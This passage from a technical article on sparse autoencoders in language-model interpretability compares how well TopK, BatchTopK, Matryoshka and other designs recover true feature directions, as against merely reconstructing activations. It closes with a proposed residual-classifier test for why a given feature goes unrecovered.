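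These sizes make the decoding problem extremely hard. The expression k log(n/k) is 101, almost exactly the number of dimensions. The explicit lower bound with C = 2 is only 18, so it does not rule out recovery. But even with the true dictionary and nonnegative coefficients, ℓ1 minimisation in a large problem with these proportions would work only up to about 16 active features per 100 dimensions. The number of active features varies around 20, and only about a fifth of the activations have 16 or fewer. A one-step readout along the true directions would do worse. If all active features had a strength of 1, only about 7 of the 20 highest readings would come from active features.

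TopK nevertheless found nearly all the directions. Learning a dictionary is a different problem from decoding one activation, and training can average over many badly decoded activations. TopK's success also proves that the data contained enough information to identify the directions, so the other three designs failed even though recovery was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on every activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions during training than a limit on the average does.

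The weaker designs' explained variance of 0.67 is not strong in 100 dimensions, though the paper describes it as reasonably strong. By the estimate used earlier for white noise, twenty columns chosen from 3,200 random directions could explain about 60% of any vector, so on the synthetic data the three weaker designs did only slightly better than an SAE that has learned no directions. Some of the paper's other results support this estimate. For SAEs with 160 active columns and decoder columns fixed at random directions, it predicts an explained variance of 0.41 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.30 on Llama-3-8B. The measured values with BatchTopK were 0.43 and 0.27.

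In the version with unequal firing rates, the most common features are active once in 16 activations and the rarest once in about 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other SAEs recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. Matryoshka found somewhat more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

The energy of the missing features depends heavily on how rare they are. In this dataset, the most common 8% of features hold about 55% of the energy, and the most common 43% hold almost 99%. If TopK's missing features were the rarest ones, they held only about 1.4% of the energy, while its residual held about 29%. Nearly all of that residual must then have come from inaccurate columns or poor encoding. The features missing from the other three SAEs held about 45% of the energy. These SAEs' residuals held less than that, so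 their columns must have reconstructed part of the missing features' contribution without recovering the features themselves.

Recovery thus varied widely at the same residual of about 29%. Even a residual of 1.4% would not have shown complete recovery, since more than half of the features could still have been missing.

TopK also scored highest when Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on the Chanin and Garriga-Alonso benchmark. With 20 active columns, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest column was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. With 100 active columns, TopK's average rose to 0.83. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka was best at detecting when features were active, so the ranking depends on the training setup and on what researchers measure.

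### Good reconstruction with inaccurate columns

Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, on real activations, separates reconstruction from recovery more clearly. They let each decoder column move during training, but required it to keep a minimum similarity to its random starting direction. The table shows explained variance for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active columns. The table's last column estimates the highest similarity any decoder column could reach with a given feature if training moved the closest starting direction straight towards it.

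| Required similarity to the random start | Explained variance | Highest possible similarity to a given feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed) | 0.43 | about 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | about 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | about 0.67 |
| No restriction | 0.85 | 1 |

An SAE can therefore explain 79% of the variance with a dictionary that would almost certainly recover no features by the 0.8 standard. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any column could exactly match a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and they conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently.

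That conclusion is a little too strong, because a column can point partly towards a feature without matching it. Letting the columns move just enough to reach a similarity of 0.4 with some feature raises the explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69. These small movements probably capture real structure in the activations, so the experiment does not prove that the columns are unrelated to the features.

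### Testing why a feature is missing

More data and a wider dictionary would remove the limit on rare features, but only together. A better decoder cannot represent a feature that has no column in the dictionary. For weak features, decoding all features together lowers the detection threshold, and more data can reveal their directions, but some will remain undetectable on individual tokens as long as the activation contains real noise. If the activation has too few dimensions for any decoder to recover the features, only a model with wider activations or fewer features active at once would help.

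Researchers could test which of these limits applies to a concept that has no column, such as one of the missing boroughs. They could collect a few thousand passages that mention it and similar passages about other places, then train a classifier on the residual to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier works on new passages, the residual contains information about the concept. They could then estimate a direction from the same passages and add it to the dictionary as a new column. If this column detects the concept reliably and shrinks the residual on the passages that mention it, the feature was recoverable and the SAE had not learned it.

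If averaging over many passages reveals a consistent direction but no decoder can detect it on single tokens, the feature is probably too weak. If a classifier trained on the full activation also fails, the concept may have no linear direction in that layer, or other features may cancel it. The classifier trained on the residual needs a control. An SAE may reconstruct related features badly whenever the concept occurs, and the classifier could learn that pattern instead of the concept. Including passages that contain the related features without the concept would show whether this has happened.
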